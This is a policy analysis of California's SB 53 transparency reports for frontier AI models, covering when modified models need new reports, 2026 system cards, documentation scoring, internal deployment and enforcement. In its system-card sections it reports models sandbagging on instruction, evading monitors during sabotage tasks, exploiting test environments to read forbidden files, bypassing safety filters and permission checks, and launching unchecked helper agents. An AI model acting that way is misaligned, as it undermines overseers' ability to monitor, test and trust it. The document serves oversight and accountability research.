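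The September 2025 rewrite removed the reasons for release, and the list in section 22757.12(c) doesn't mention them, but a company must still publish them if it promises to in the framework that SB 53 requires. McCaslin and colleagues quote a promise of this kind from a 2025 policy, in which OpenAI said it would publish "our reasoning for the deployment decision" with its test results. Pinecrest's framework requires only a committee review. Its informative report discloses that one member voted against releasing Heron, but Pinecrest would not have to explain why the other five disagreed.

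SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check the report either. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, Governor Newsom told a state agency to study whether independent bodies should verify transparency reports. The recommendations that followed in November favor independent testing and verification at every stage of a model's development, but until the Legislature acts, readers of Heron's report have to trust the 58 percent figure without outside verification.

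## When a modified model needs a new report

Heron's report describes the model that Pinecrest released on March 9, 2027. Pinecrest might later train Heron further, connect it to new tools, let customers fine-tune it, or loosen a filter, without changing its name. After any of these changes, the March test results could stop reflecting how the model behaves. SB 53 therefore requires a new report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but the law does not define the phrase.

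A model's name isn't enough to tell whether it needs a new report. In a data disclosure attached to its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) gave September 2024 as the approximate start of training for Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast. The shared date suggests, but doesn't prove, that the four models have a common base, and their names don't show how much they differ.

### What California leaves to developers

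Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a large developer must describe in its framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". As with the framework's other promises, the clearer this test is, the more tightly it binds the developer.

Saltmarsh must also publish a new report if it substantially modifies its model. But because it doesn't need a framework, it never has to disclose what it counts as a substantial modification. A critic who thought it had skipped a report could argue only from the undefined phrase.

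The law's trigger also requires a new or modified version of the *model*. Heron's biology filter is a separate, smaller model, and Pinecrest can loosen it without changing Heron's weights. SB 53 defines an AI model as a "machine-based system", which somewhat supports counting the filter as part of Heron, but most people would read "model" more narrowly. Publishing Heron's weights raises a similar problem, because the downloaded model would be identical to the one customers already use. On a plain reading, Pinecrest could publish the weights without a new report unless its framework promised one.

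Even when a new report is due, California's list of required disclosures doesn't include what changed in the model, so readers may have to compare the old and new reports to find out.

### The companies' tests

Google has the most explicit test. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, sets two conditions for considering whether a later version of a model is substantially modified and needs a full assessment. The version must have "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance", and Google must believe that the gain "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks. The September 2025 framework required a further assessment whenever the first condition was met, so the newer wording gives Google more room to decide against one.

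To apply the test, Google compares a newly trained version with the last one it fully assessed, on measures such as size, the kinds of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. It may also run short, automated versions of its dangerous-capability tests. The passage links these checks to a new assessment and doesn't mention a new public report, although the term "substantial modification" suggests that Google had the disclosure rules in mind. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organization GovAI, welcomes the clearer account of when Google reassesses new versions, but its main criticism is that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

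Meta announced its current framework on April 8, in Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). It calls its reports on individual models "preparedness reports". According to Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, it will publish one, "as appropriate", when it releases an updated model that:

- took "a substantial increase in computing resources" compared with the last version that had a report;
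- has crossed one of Meta's risk thresholds; or
- has "significant changes that materially increase capabilities in preparedness-relevant domains", for example through new tools, new kinds of input or output, or scaffolding (software that helps a model work through long tasks).

Meta will also update an existing report when circumstances materially change its earlier risk assessment, such as after a major incident or when it openly releases a previously closed model. This is the broadest of the companies' tests, but Meta doesn't specify numerically how large an increase in computing counts as "substantial".

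Meta also plans to try some versions on a small percentage of users before a wider release, and to publish what it learned in the later report. California's law has no exception for small audiences, so Meta would have to rely on the exception for evaluation, which fits a short experiment better than a trial that runs for months.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on May 28, does not use the phrase "substantially modified". For its European Model Reports, the company follows the Code's rule and will update a report if the basis for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined", for example by further training or by new integrations that raise the risk. OpenAI treats the Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document, so it could argue that this rule covers both. But it limits the rule to models subject to the EU's AI Act, which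 weakens that argument.

xAI's framework has no test for when a modified model needs a new report. In the version dated June 30, xAI (2026) promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. It "may" also run smaller evaluations after it updates a model, after a serious incident, "if the model's use or integrations into xAI's systems materially increase risk", or if it has another reason to think that the basis for accepting the risks has changed. These evaluations are meant to help xAI decide whether to update its evaluation report, but the framework does not explain what result would lead to an update. The December 2025 version, which xAI described as complying with SB 53, had no test either.

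On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In announcing its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic also called for a federal law requiring developers to update their system cards "if models are substantially modified". Like California's law, the announcement doesn't define that phrase, so it gives no test to compare with Google's or Meta's.

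### The federal bill's definition

Congress may replace the undefined phrase with a defined one. The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte dated July 22, 2026, defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its three examples are letting users fine-tune the model in a new way, releasing its weights, and adding a new feature.

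This is nearly the reverse of Google's approach. Google looks for changes in what the model can do, while the bill covers changes in how people get to use it. The bill would settle the doubt about published weights, which matters because a company cannot take them back. But its examples leave out further training. If Pinecrest made Heron much better at biology and offered it through the same app on the same terms, the company could argue that nothing about the deployment had changed. The more capable version might still count as a "new" model, which also requires a report, but the bill does not define "new". The bill's rule for counting computing power lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside any "other substantial modification", so there the same words seem to include training.

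The definition is also somewhat circular. A change counts as substantial only if it makes a risk assessment necessary, and each large developer would describe its own process for deciding that. To address this, the bill would require a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, to issue regulations within 180 days of enactment with criteria for deciding which modifications are substantial. Developers would also have to describe the modification in the new report, which California doesn't require.

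### Five changes to Heron

Suppose Pinecrest makes these changes, one at a time:

- **Point release.** It trains Heron a little longer, with 2 percent more computing power, and calls the result Heron 1.1. Programming improves, but the biology and hacking scores barely move.
- **Larger context window.** Heron can now take in 1 million tokens of text at once, up from 200,000.
- **Computer-use tool.** Heron can click and type on a user's computer. Pinecrest did not retrain it.
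- **Published weights.** Anyone can download Heron.
- **Weakened safeguard.** After complaints about blocked homework questions, Pinecrest loosens the biology filter, which now stops 85 percent of dangerous requests in English instead of 97 percent. Of the 2,000 requests in Pinecrest's test, 300 get through, up from 60.

The table shows whether each change would probably call for a new or updated report. For Google, it shows whether the change would count as substantial.

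| Change | Google DeepMind | Meta | OpenAI | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point release | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Larger context window | Depends on test results | Depends on test results | Depends on test results | Possibly, as a new feature |
| Computer-use tool | Unclear without retraining | Yes, if it materially raises a dangerous capability | Yes, if it materially increases risk | Yes, if it calls for a risk assessment |
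| Published weights | No, since capabilities are the same | Yes, as a listed example | Probably | Yes, if it calls for a risk assessment |
| Weakened safeguard | No, since capabilities are the same | Probably | Probably | Unclear |

xAI's triggers could lead to an evaluation in any of the five cases, but the framework doesn't settle whether a report would follow. An OpenAI "probably" is also worth less to the public than one from Meta, since OpenAI's rule concerns a document that goes to the EU's AI Office.

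The point release is an easy case, and all the tests seem to give the right answer. A list of features isn't enough to decide the context window case. With room for a whole company's code, Heron might break into 7 of 10 simulated networks instead of 3, passing Pinecrest's threshold of 6. Each of the three companies' tests would then probably be met. If it broke into 4, probably none would be. Pinecrest can't know which without testing Heron on the simulated networks again.

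Google's answer on the computer-use tool is less careless than it looks, because the company tries to test each model with the kinds of tools that people are likely to build around it. The original assessment may therefore already have covered this one. A tool added later might not prompt a new check, since Google normally checks for capability changes after a round of training.

The tests differ most on the release of the weights and the change to the safeguard, neither of which alters Heron's abilities. Under other parts of its framework, Google weighs the benefits of an open release against the risks and assesses safeguards for models that reach its danger thresholds. Neither step depends on whether the model has been substantially modified, so Google could do both and still conclude that no new report was due. That would be a serious omission for readers of Heron's report, which would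 still give the 97 percent figure after it had stopped being true.

### When somebody else modifies the model

Once Pinecrest has published Heron's weights, other people can change it. Suppose a two-person firm fine-tunes Heron on 100 million tokens of text to stop it refusing requests, and posts the result online. By the formula used earlier, this takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 2.4 × 10^20 operations

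or less than a four-hundred-thousandth of what Pinecrest used. The altered Heron is still a frontier model, because the count includes the original training. But the firm has used far too little computing power of its own to be a frontier developer in California. Pinecrest is a frontier developer, but it did not make or release the altered version. Nobody owes a report on it.

The answer changes if the modifier has trained a frontier model of its own. Saltmarsh is already a frontier developer, and the law requires such a company to report on a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model", whether or not it made the original. Read literally, the law would require Saltmarsh to report on its altered Heron but would not require the two-person firm to report on an identical one. The FRONTIER Act puts the duty on the frontier developer "of such model". Its definition of a developer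 lacks California's explicit condition about the computing power the developer itself used, so someone could argue that the two-person firm qualifies, though this would be a surprising result for a bill aimed at frontier AI.

Voluntary documents don't fill the gap. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 498 had a model card, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy. The cards rarely disclosed in a standard way which other models had shaped a model's behavior, for example by generating its training data, so users often couldn't tell where its safety training came from. The researchers propose a standard safety card that would include this history. Original developers often have no practical way to monitor what others do with their weights, and 61 percent of the models had permissive licenses, which leave little room for restrictions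 on use.

The last good time for a report is when the original developer publishes the weights. Pinecrest could test beforehand how cheaply someone can remove Heron's refusals, and include the result in the report. Unfortunately, California's wording may not require a new report at that point.

### Numbers or judgment

A fixed threshold would be simpler than any of these tests. A law could require a new report whenever a developer has added 10 percent to a model's training compute since the last report. Developers would know in advance when they had to publish a new report, and a regulator with access to their records could check whether they had complied.

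Whether an update reaches a 10 percent threshold depends on which earlier version it is compared with. If Pinecrest made three updates of 4 percent each, none would reach 10 percent alone, but together they would add 12 percent to the version in the last report. Meta and Google both compare a new version with the last one they reported on or assessed, so they count small changes cumulatively.

But a compute trigger would miss four of the five changes to Heron, or all five if the point release stayed at 2 percent. The two-person firm's version would also fall far below the trigger. Test scores are closer to what matters, but they are harder to turn into a rule. When Anthropic explained the third version of its voluntary safety policy, it wrote that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

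Most of the frameworks rely on judgment because it can take account of all five changes. But the company making the judgment would rather not write another report, and outsiders don't see when it decides against one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked both quantitative thresholds and "clear decision authority". A company with neither can decide informally and leave little for anyone to examine later.

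Requiring a new report for every change could also delay improvements. California requires the report by the time of deployment, so a company might put off an urgent repair to a safeguard until it finished the report, or save up small improvements for one large release.

The best compromise is probably to list a few events that always require at least an updated report and leave everything else to judgment. Publishing a model's weights, offering new fine-tuning access and adding tools that let a model act on a computer are good candidates, because outsiders can see these changes and notice if no report appears. A weakened filter is harder for outsiders to spot, so it would need its own rule, such as a duty to correct any published safeguard figure that is no longer accurate.

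## What developers published in 2026 and what readers found missing

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on September 3, the day the company released the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17, also launch day, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated September 1, in the week those models came out. None of these releases repeated the delays of 2025, and the cards contain far more than California requires. Readers now complain instead that the cards are too long and too unlike one another to compare, and that they often can't tell how a company got from a test result to its conclusion.

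### Two cards against California's list

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is about 210 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos blocks fewer requests about biology and cybersecurity and is open only to vetted people and organizations. Most of the seven basic facts are in the card's first few pages.

| Item in SB 53 | Entry in Anthropic's card |
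|---|---|
| Developer's website | The company's home page, on the cover |
| A way to contact the developer | A link to the support page |
| Release date | The date on the cover; the introduction gives no separate release date |
| Languages | Claude is "multilingual", with quality that varies by language; the introduction names no languages |
| Kinds of output | Text only |
| Intended uses | No section of their own; the summary mentions coding, knowledge work and problem-solving |
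| Restrictions on use | A link to the usage policy, and the vetting for Mythos |

The entry on languages is the weakest because a Tamil speaker cannot tell from "multilingual" whether Anthropic supports Tamil, although a later chapter has scores on two multilingual tests. The report only links to the usage policy, which raises the question, discussed earlier, of whether it "contains" the restrictions in that policy.

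The GPT-6 Astra card has no introduction of this kind. It goes from a safety overview to training data, OpenAI's internal use of the model, and test results. Someone who wants to know the supported languages has to search further in the card or on OpenAI's other pages. OpenAI describes intended uses in its launch posts, for instance. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says Astra is for "your hardest projects" and Sol is for everyday work, but these descriptions don't rule out any uses.

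Both companies put much more effort into the subjects of the four summaries.

| Summary | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Risks assessed | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misalignment, cyberattacks, manipulation | Cyberattacks and the other categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, misalignment, how well people can monitor the model |
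| Main results | Could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one; catastrophic risk from misalignment is "low", up from "very low" | First OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity; harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Outside evaluators | METR, on AI research; others tested versions with and without training to refuse harmful requests | The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, on alignment; the institute also on monitoring; Gray Swan, on hidden malicious instructions |
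| Other steps | Filters for biology and cybersecurity; vetting for Mythos | Monitoring for misaligned behavior whenever the model uses tools; encrypted copies of the model; stronger training against jailbreaks |

OpenAI and Anthropic both name their outside evaluators, which the law does not clearly require. OpenAI gives the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research their own sections. Anthropic says that it ran most of the evaluations itself and that outsiders' findings inform its launch decisions. Anthropic's introduction doesn't state how long the outsiders had access, one of the details that California's legislators deleted from the bill.

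The cards also include results that a company might have preferred to leave out. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on tests without being noticed when instructed to, and could sometimes evade internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to access.

Some of the numbers are hard to interpret, however. Anthropic found cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching helper agents with those checks switched off. It reports that these cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the completions it monitored, but the summary doesn't give the number of completions monitored. If it was 100 million, there could have been nearly 10,000 cases.

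Companies also have discretion in interpreting their own test results. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a covert influence campaign, and the score fell within the range for the company's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy to distinguish between strong models and because the people being influenced were simulated. Both reasons are fair, but the same flaws mean the test can't show that the risk is low.

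Anthropic also contradicts itself about safeguards. In the summary, it describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable, but in the introduction it describes the model as having "no safeguards". Anthropic may mean that its testers used Mythos without the filters that customers encounter. Readers need to know which description is correct to interpret the scores.

Companies also change cards after publishing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on June 9, and two days later the company corrected several charts labeled with the wrong model's name. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health test after finding that it had set up the test incorrectly, and removed a chart it thought was confusing. Both companies listed these changes in the cards, although SB 53 doesn't require a change log. OpenAI later covered two more models, GPT-6 Sol and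 GPT-6 Luna, in an appendix to the Astra card. This avoids repetition, but readers who want Luna's report have to know to look in the Astra card.

### A biology exercise, step by step

On November 9, Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two days later, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who writes very long reviews of the major companies' system cards, reviewed the new card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and quoted the main results of a biology exercise.

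Anthropic worries that a model could help someone develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. The company believes the main obstacle is a shortage of experts, so a model reaches Anthropic's upper threshold, CB-2, if it can do the work of those experts. The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns known weapons.

Teams used Mythos 5.2 to work on one of two scenarios and then submitted reports, which graders scored. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Anthropic presumably chose these topics as safe substitutes for weapons work.

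The best report came from a team of bacteriophage experts. No report, including those from earlier exercises, has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

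Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data, but poor at judging whether an idea was new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

If the teams used all sixteen hours, or two working days, the graders' estimate means the model made the work about 7.5 times faster. The same calculation gives 4.2 for Opus 5.5, assuming the same time limit. So the estimated speedup grew by almost 80 percent between two models released about seven weeks apart, while feasibility stayed low. Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable if feasibility matters more, since an unworkable plan does not produce a weapon, however quickly a team reaches it. If feasibility scores start to rise, the speedup will look much more worrying.

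An outsider can check whether the conclusion fits the scores and compare the scores with the previous model's. They can also see that both findings about time are opinions, because the graders estimated how long the work would have taken and the participants guessed what they could have done alone. Timing similar teams that worked without the model would give stronger evidence.

Repeating the exercise is much harder because it would require access to Mythos and willing experts. No one can judge whether a report deserved 3 out of 10 without reading it, and publishing the reports might be unwise if the methods would also work for weapons.

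Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but wanted to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Without a stated number, readers cannot tell whether a feasibility score of 4 would have changed the decision or whether it would have taken an 8. The hypothetical Pinecrest avoided this problem by setting its 40 percent threshold before it tested Heron. Anthropic may have good reasons not to do the same, since a single score is a crude measure of whether a model can replace an expert. But Mowshowitz also doubted that the current method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

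The assessment of AI research includes a specific number, so readers can see what critics are disputing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the company's pace of development. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz cited that estimate in disputing Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for autonomous AI research. METR's central estimate is just below 2 and its upper estimate is well above it, so the evidence doesn't settle the dispute.

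### Thirty-two hours of reading

Few people have time to read cards as closely as Mowshowitz does. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) counted roughly 476,000 words across 22 model and system cards and their related release pages, which would take almost 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The system cards averaged 30,700 words, or about two hours each, and Anthropic's were the longest on average.

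The cards also come out often. Anthropic alone released eight models or pairs of models between April and November 2026, so a reader keeping up with its cards would have had a new one to study about once a month.

Much of the text changes little from one card to the next. Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences in the section on how Anthropic trained Mythos 5.2. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that OpenAI's card has to include many unsurprising results "in case something goes wrong", and skips as many of them as possible. Those passages make the surprising results harder to find, but they could matter a great deal after an accident, when investigators want to know what the company tested.

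Campsie and colleagues, who write for the newsletter Free Systems, found the cards difficult to compare. Some cards are mostly about what a model can do, and others are mostly about safety. Two companies may report the same benchmark but let their models reason for different lengths of time or use different software. The leading models all score near the top on many older tests. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes good results on a safety test less convincing.

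Comparisons can be unreliable even between one company's models. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that scores for its older models may come from later versions of those models, and that most scores in earlier cards are not directly comparable with the new ones. It also dropped two tests of resistance to hidden malicious instructions because recent models already scored near the maximum. On a test it kept, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79 percent with Astra, which means that about one-eighteenth as many succeeded. Readers want this kind of comparison, which is possible here because OpenAI gave both models the same test.

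Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website by Campsie and colleagues, condenses each model's documents into a summary the size of a Pokémon card. It covers 28 models from nine companies, including two from Google DeepMind, three from Meta and one from xAI, Grok 4.6, which Campsie and colleagues describe as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. The entry for GPT-6 Astra leads with a capability score of 99 and results for interactive reasoning and mathematics. It is much easier to read than the 28,000 words behind it, but anyone who read only the entry would miss OpenAI's finding that the model can develop new cyberattacks against well-protected systems.

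The word counts also have limits as evidence, because Free Systems chose which cards to include and a long card can still be evasive. They do show that publishing a card on time no longer guarantees that anyone outside the company will read and understand it.

### How the AI Transparency Atlas scores a card

Software may be able to read all the cards if people can't. The AI Transparency Atlas, the 2025 project that found 97 different names for sections about usage, also scored the documentation of 50 models automatically. Mamirov and colleagues had a program search the web for each model's documents. Three language models then rated each topic as "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority rating counted. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3.

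The total depends heavily on how much each topic is worth.

| Section of the Atlas | Points out of 100 | Closest items in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation, such as jailbreaks, deception and false statements | 25 | Few, unless the company's framework covers them |
| Critical risk | 20 | Weapons (5) and cyberattacks (5) |
| Model details | 15 | Developer (1) and release date (0.5) |
| Training data | 15 | None |
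| Intended use | 10 | Intended uses (5) and uses to avoid (3) |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 | Outputs (2) |
| Hardware, software and energy | 5 | None |
| Risk mitigations | 4 | Safeguards and other steps (4) |

A company could disclose nothing about its training data, hardware, software or energy use and still score 80, roughly what the best companies achieved. That helps explain why xAI did much better here than on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses, which are worth many points.

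On the same scale, a report that thoroughly covered only California's required items would earn about 25.5 points, the sum of the matching items in the table. Tests of deception would add 4 more if the company's framework required them. California requires a summary about outside evaluators, but the Atlas has no separate item for them, though red-teaming results are worth 1 point.

The weights also affect which gaps look largest. Mamirov and colleagues report that the 50 models lost 148 points in total on deception, 124 on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 on child safety. Each of these topics is worth 4 points per model, or 200 in total, so the models lost 74 percent of the available points on deception. Energy use is worth only 1 point per model. If no company had disclosed it, the total loss would have been only 50 points, and the gap would have looked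 minor.

Giving safety more weight is reasonable, but it reflects a view about what matters, and someone concerned about copyright or climate would choose differently. Another weakness is that the AI judges look for substantive information on a topic but cannot verify it. A company could probably raise its score by adding a few specific paragraphs on each topic, without running any new tests.

Mamirov and colleagues also studied 100 model cards on Hugging Face, where most models are far too small for SB 53 to cover. More than 90 percent of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing needs and performance metrics. About 65 percent discussed safety evaluation, often only superficially. When nobody requires particular information, developers seem to document what other engineers need to use the model.

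### Proposals for better reports

Mamirov and colleagues propose that all developers of high-impact models fill in the same 20 to 30 essential fields, such as intended uses, main benchmarks and known risks, in a machine-readable format. This would be little extra work for a company that already writes a 200-page card. Readers could find facts more easily, but the test results would be just as hard to interpret.

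Evaluation Cards, the project behind the 2026 audit of published test results described earlier, attaches the details of a test to each score to help readers interpret it. For example, a reader might see that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH", a well-known mathematics test. Reuel and colleagues trace this score to the advanced questions in a 500-question version of the test, as reported by one organization. Their software also shows who reported the result and flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, and differences that make two scores hard to compare.

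Reuel and colleagues derived their list of what to report from 52 papers on evaluation, then applied the system to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases.

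That last figure matters because companies often use a score to decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold. If two competent testers can disagree by more than 5 percent, a model that scores slightly below the threshold may in fact have reached it. A report would be more useful if the company explained how close the score was to the threshold and how much it might vary.

Evaluation Cards would add little work for developers because software collects the information from existing documents, but this also means the cards can't include anything the developer never published. Reuel and colleagues leave decisions made before a test, such as committing to a particular protocol, to separate registration systems. An Evaluation Card might therefore record Heron's 58 percent in great detail but could not prove that Pinecrest chose its 40 percent line in advance.

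For biology and chemistry, the 28-point STREAM checklist already lists what companies should report about each test. Following it mainly takes staff time, plus care in deciding what to redact. The checklist would have less effect on exercises like the one with Mythos 5.2 if the company had no trigger score to report.

### Reporting on models that companies use themselves

Charnock and colleagues suggest what companies could disclose about the models they use internally, both to the public and in confidential reports such as those California requires. They define internal deployment by the task, so it covers any model that does sensitive work such as AI research or maintaining core systems, even if customers can also use that model. Their questions fall into four groups:

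- **Capabilities:** How does the model differ from the public ones, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models does it use?
- **Usage:** How long does it work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- **Safety mitigations:** What monitoring is in place, and has anyone tried to help the model fool it?
- **Governance:** Who has access, which uses does the company prohibit, and how does it respond to worrying behavior?

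In its chapter on the internal deployment of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that it monitors all internal work in which Astra models use tools, can page a human to stop a task, and requires the model to pass alignment tests before wider internal use. It also reports pausing work that did not comply with these rules. The chapter doesn't give figures for how long Astra works alone or how much of its output people review. Those figures would help readers judge how much damage an error could do before someone noticed.

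Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure carries risks. The share of computing power that a company devotes to internal models could reveal its plans, and a sudden increase might push rivals to speed up too. Details of monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid it. They suggest that companies round the figures they publish or delay their release. Developers could report benchmark results after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They concede that a company may still suffer for disclosing a worrying practice, even if it shares the details only with a regulator.

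### What California still has to decide

These proposals depend on companies' cooperation unless a government adopts them. In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026, Ziosi and co-authors argue that California's early choices about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports will shape its oversight for years. Of these choices, the level of detail in frameworks affects transparency reports most directly.

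They also want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. This would take money and people with rare skills, many of whom work for the companies. Since finishing work on the report, one member of its writing group has moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, but they are not evidence of bias.

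### Should the reports look alike?

A standard format would make the reports easier to compare. A journalist who wants to know which companies let outsiders test their models for biological risk now has to search hundreds of pages from each company. With a standard format, the journalist could read one line per company and easily see which answers were missing.

Requiring standard tests could have drawbacks. If California had required the two tests of hidden instructions that OpenAI has since dropped, the company would have had to keep reporting near-perfect scores that were no longer very informative. Campsie and colleagues point out that companies often invent their own tests because the existing ones don't capture the risks they care about. A company that had passed every test on a fixed list might also see little reason to look for other dangers, and its competitors could miss the same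 ones.

But replacing tests too freely makes it impossible to see whether models are getting more dangerous. A company could avoid this by running an old test alongside its replacement for one or two model generations. OpenAI did something similar when it updated some of its alignment tests in September and published Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. The main drawback is that the extra runs take computing power and staff time.

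So it makes more sense to standardize what each card reports than which tests companies run. A one-page index at the front of each card could show where each of California's eleven items appears. For each major risk, it could also list the test, the model version, the score, the score that would have changed the decision, and who checked the result. Companies could still choose their own tests, and where a threshold rests on judgment, they could say so instead of giving a number.

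More detail would not always improve these reports, because it can create security risks and another hundred pages would bury the important findings even deeper. Reuel and colleagues designed separate views of the same information for researchers and policy readers. Companies could similarly give most readers a short summary, specialists the full methods, and regulators anything too dangerous to publish. A short summary makes it easier for a company to choose flattering results, so readers need a way to trace each claim to the full evidence.

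## Complaints, penalties and legal objections, 2026

In 2026 a watchdog group twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and California's Attorney General sued the company over a cyberattack by its AI agents. But the lawsuit relies on older, more general laws. As of early December, the Attorney General had announced no case seeking penalties under SB 53.

### Three duties and one penalty

A complaint about a company's safety disclosures can rest on three duties in SB 53, each with its own kind of evidence.

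| Duty | Who owes it | Where the evidence would usually be | Does good faith excuse a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a compliant report on time | All frontier developers; only large ones owe the four summaries | The report and its publication date | No |
| Follow the published framework | Large frontier developers | Mostly the company's internal records | No |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement | All frontier developers, about catastrophic risk and how they manage it; large ones also about following their frameworks | The statement, and records that contradict it | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable |

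The false-statement rule applies beyond transparency reports, so it could cover a blog post or an interview. Its exception protects a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a Pinecrest employee accidentally copied an older model's biology score into Heron's report, making Heron look much weaker than it was. Pinecrest would have published the number in good faith, but the Attorney General could argue that publishing it without a check was unreasonable.

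Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for breaching any of these duties or failing to report a critical safety incident. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The section applies only to "a large frontier developer", so if a smaller company such as Saltmarsh falsely told customers that it had tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, it would break the law but owe no penalty under this section. The Attorney General might still be able to sue Saltmarsh under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices.

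Outsiders can check a report's date and contents, but they rarely see whether a company followed its framework. SB 53 therefore protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe their company has broken the law and tell the Attorney General. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally and update them monthly on the investigation. From January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly anonymized report on these employees' disclosures.

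### The GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating it, the first public accusation under the law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had called it the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The dispute was about that framework because OpenAI had not yet published the Frontier Governance Framework it now uses for SB 53.

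The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said the "high" rating required special safeguards against misalignment. These are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had included this explanation in the model's system card. Based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

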